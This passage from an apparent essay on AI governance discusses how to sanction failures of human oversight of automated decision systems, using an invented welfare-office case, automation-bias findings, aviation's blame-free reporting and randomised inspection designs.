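Organisations also tend to start with whatever is easiest to show. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023) cites a study of 6,579 popular websites, which found that the share with a privacy policy had risen to 84.5 per cent and that the increase stopped abruptly once the GDPR was in force. Fines for poor human oversight could similarly lead organisations to produce training certificates and signed instructions unless the observer measures how many errors reviewers catch.

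### Who should pay

Sanctions work best on whoever could have prevented the failure and gained from letting it happen. At the welfare office, this is usually the operator, which sets the number of reviewers and their daily targets.

The software company, as the provider, should answer for the design. It put the evidence in a separate program, and a sanction that made it redesign the screen would help every other office that uses the product. Fining the company for the office's staff shortage would achieve nothing, because the company can't hire reviewers for its customers and would only add the fine to their bills.

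Managers are harder to sanction. The manager in the invented audit asked twice for more staff, and somebody above her refused. The person who refused pays nothing when the office is fined, particularly if he has since moved to another ministry. British bank regulation makes each senior manager responsible for a named area, and the regulator can fine or ban a manager who didn't take reasonable steps to prevent a breach there. A similar rule for human oversight would require each operator to name the person who decides how much time reviewers get. But managers may then spend their effort documenting reasonable steps.

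Labour law offers an argument for keeping the overseer last in this order. Zappalà (2026), in *Sorveglianza umana e diligenza nel controllo dell'algoritmo*, argues that an employee can be liable for poor oversight only after the employer has proved that it did everything needed to make oversight possible. The employer must have assessed the risks, trained the employee, told her which faults to look for, and set out how she may depart from the system's output. Until then, in Zappalà's view, oversight is the organisation's responsibility.

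Her reason is that nobody can yet say what a diligent overseer does. A surgeon's colleagues know which mistakes a competent surgeon avoids, but overseers of AI have no such shared standard. A court judging an overseer would have to invent one, and the less anyone understands the system, the easier it is to say that the overseer should have been more critical. This is a legal form of Elish's moral crumple zone. Zappalà thinks the risk is already present in Italy, where a draft code of conduct would require public employees to continually verify what AI systems produce.

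The EU's directive on platform work, which covers companies such as ride-hailing and delivery services, protects overseers more than the AI Act does. Zappalà points out that platforms must employ enough people to oversee their systems and may not dismiss or discipline them for doing so. If a review finds that a system's decisions discriminate against workers, the platform must change the system or, if necessary, stop using it.

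### Punishing overseers

There is a case for punishing some individuals. A reviewer who has 12 minutes per file and a good screen, but confirms flags without reading the files so she can leave early, is harming people by choice. Better organisation can't prevent every such case, and colleagues who read their files may resent it if nothing happens to her. Doctors and pilots accept that they can lose their licences. The laboratory result that people check more when they must answer for their accuracy also offers some support.

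But most missed errors don't look like this. *Automation bias* affects even very experienced specialists. In an experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that very experienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent. Among inexperienced ones, it fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent. The setting was artificial, with wrong suggestions in 12 of the last 40 cases, but an error that most experts make under the same conditions is weak proof of negligence.

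Punishment can also make overseers defensive. Suppose a reviewer who has no time to read faces a penalty of A for each missed error and B for each correct flag she rejects. If one flag in ten is wrong, her expected penalty is 0.1 × A for confirming a flag unread and 0.9 × B for rejecting it unread. If the office punishes only missed errors, she should reject every flag, and the system can no longer stop any fraud. If it punishes both mistakes equally, she should confirm every flag. She should switch from confirming to rejecting once A exceeds nine times B, but neither penalty gets her to read the files, because she still has 3.6 minutes for each.

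In practice she would respond to the mistakes that are discovered. If one wrongly stopped claimant in twenty appeals, about 30 of the 600 missed errors a month will come back to the office, while a wrongly rejected flag may never do so, so she would learn to fear the claimants who complain. In medicine the defensive choice could be to follow the machine, because a doctor who overrides correct advice has a record against her. Liu and Wu also warn that clinicians may decide defensively if they bear most of the liability.

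The greatest harm from sanctions may be that reviewers keep quiet about their own mistakes. A reviewer who realises on Tuesday that she wrongly stopped a payment on Monday can correct it with a phone call, but she may not make the call if admitting the mistake could get her punished.

### Reporting without blame in aviation

Aviation regulators have tried to solve this problem by protecting staff who report mistakes. Since 1976, American pilots, controllers and other aviation staff have been able to report mistakes and hazards to NASA, which doesn't regulate them. NASA removes the names before it shares the reports with the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days normally avoids a fine or licence suspension, even if the regulator learns of the violation another way. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. EU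 law likewise forbids employers from punishing aviation staff for what they report, except for wilful misconduct or serious disregard of an obvious risk.

An observer could protect overseers from sanctions when they report their own lapses. A reviewer might report that she confirmed 40 files on a Friday without reading them, to meet her target. With ten such reports, the observer would know where to inspect. Another institution, such as a university, could collect the reports so that reviewers needn't trust the body that sanctions their employer. The protection should cover only the individual, because if it extended to the office, a manager could escape an order by having the staff report the understaffing first.

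The scheme would work less well for reviewers than for pilots. A pilot who descends to the wrong altitude usually finds out within minutes, but a reviewer seldom learns which of her confirmations were mistakes. The office would first have to tell reviewers how appeals ended, and even then they would learn of only about 30 errors a month. Reports also can't replace measurement, because a rise in their number could mean more mistakes or more honest reporting.

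Aviation uses both blame-free reporting and sanctions. The regulator inspects airlines, fines them and grounds aircraft. Blame-free reporting can coexist with these sanctions because protecting a pilot's report doesn't shield her airline from them.

### Letting chance choose whom to inspect

An authority that can visit only some operators could choose them at random, as California did, to learn what its sanctions achieve. It could divide 600 offices into four groups of 150. The first group would get no visit, the second a visit with advice, the third a visit with a corrective order and a date for reinspection, and the fourth an order and a fine. A year later, a separate team would plant errors in all 600 offices and measure how many were caught. If detection rates vary by about 20 percentage points between offices, groups of this size would usually reveal a difference of 6.5 points between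 two groups, which is roughly the gain to expect from the Californian result. The tests would take 60,000 hours, or a year's work for 38 people.

A court might reject a study that assigns different fines by lottery to offices with the same failure. The AI Act lets member states decide whether authorities can fine public bodies, so some may allow fines on a welfare office and others may not. Researchers could instead compare offices in these two groups of countries before and after the rules start, though the cookie figures show how much countries differ for other reasons.

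Measuring deterrence requires a test on offices that nobody has visited yet. The observer could tell half of them that their chance of an inspection next year is 20 per cent and the other half that it is 2 per cent, then inspect at those rates. If the offices with the higher chance hire more reviewers than the others before any inspector arrives, the threat of inspection works.

The effect of punishing individuals needs a separate comparison. Managers in some offices would see each reviewer's score on the planted errors and could act on it, while managers in others would see only the combined result. The test should include correct flags as well as wrong ones, to show whether a team has become defensive.
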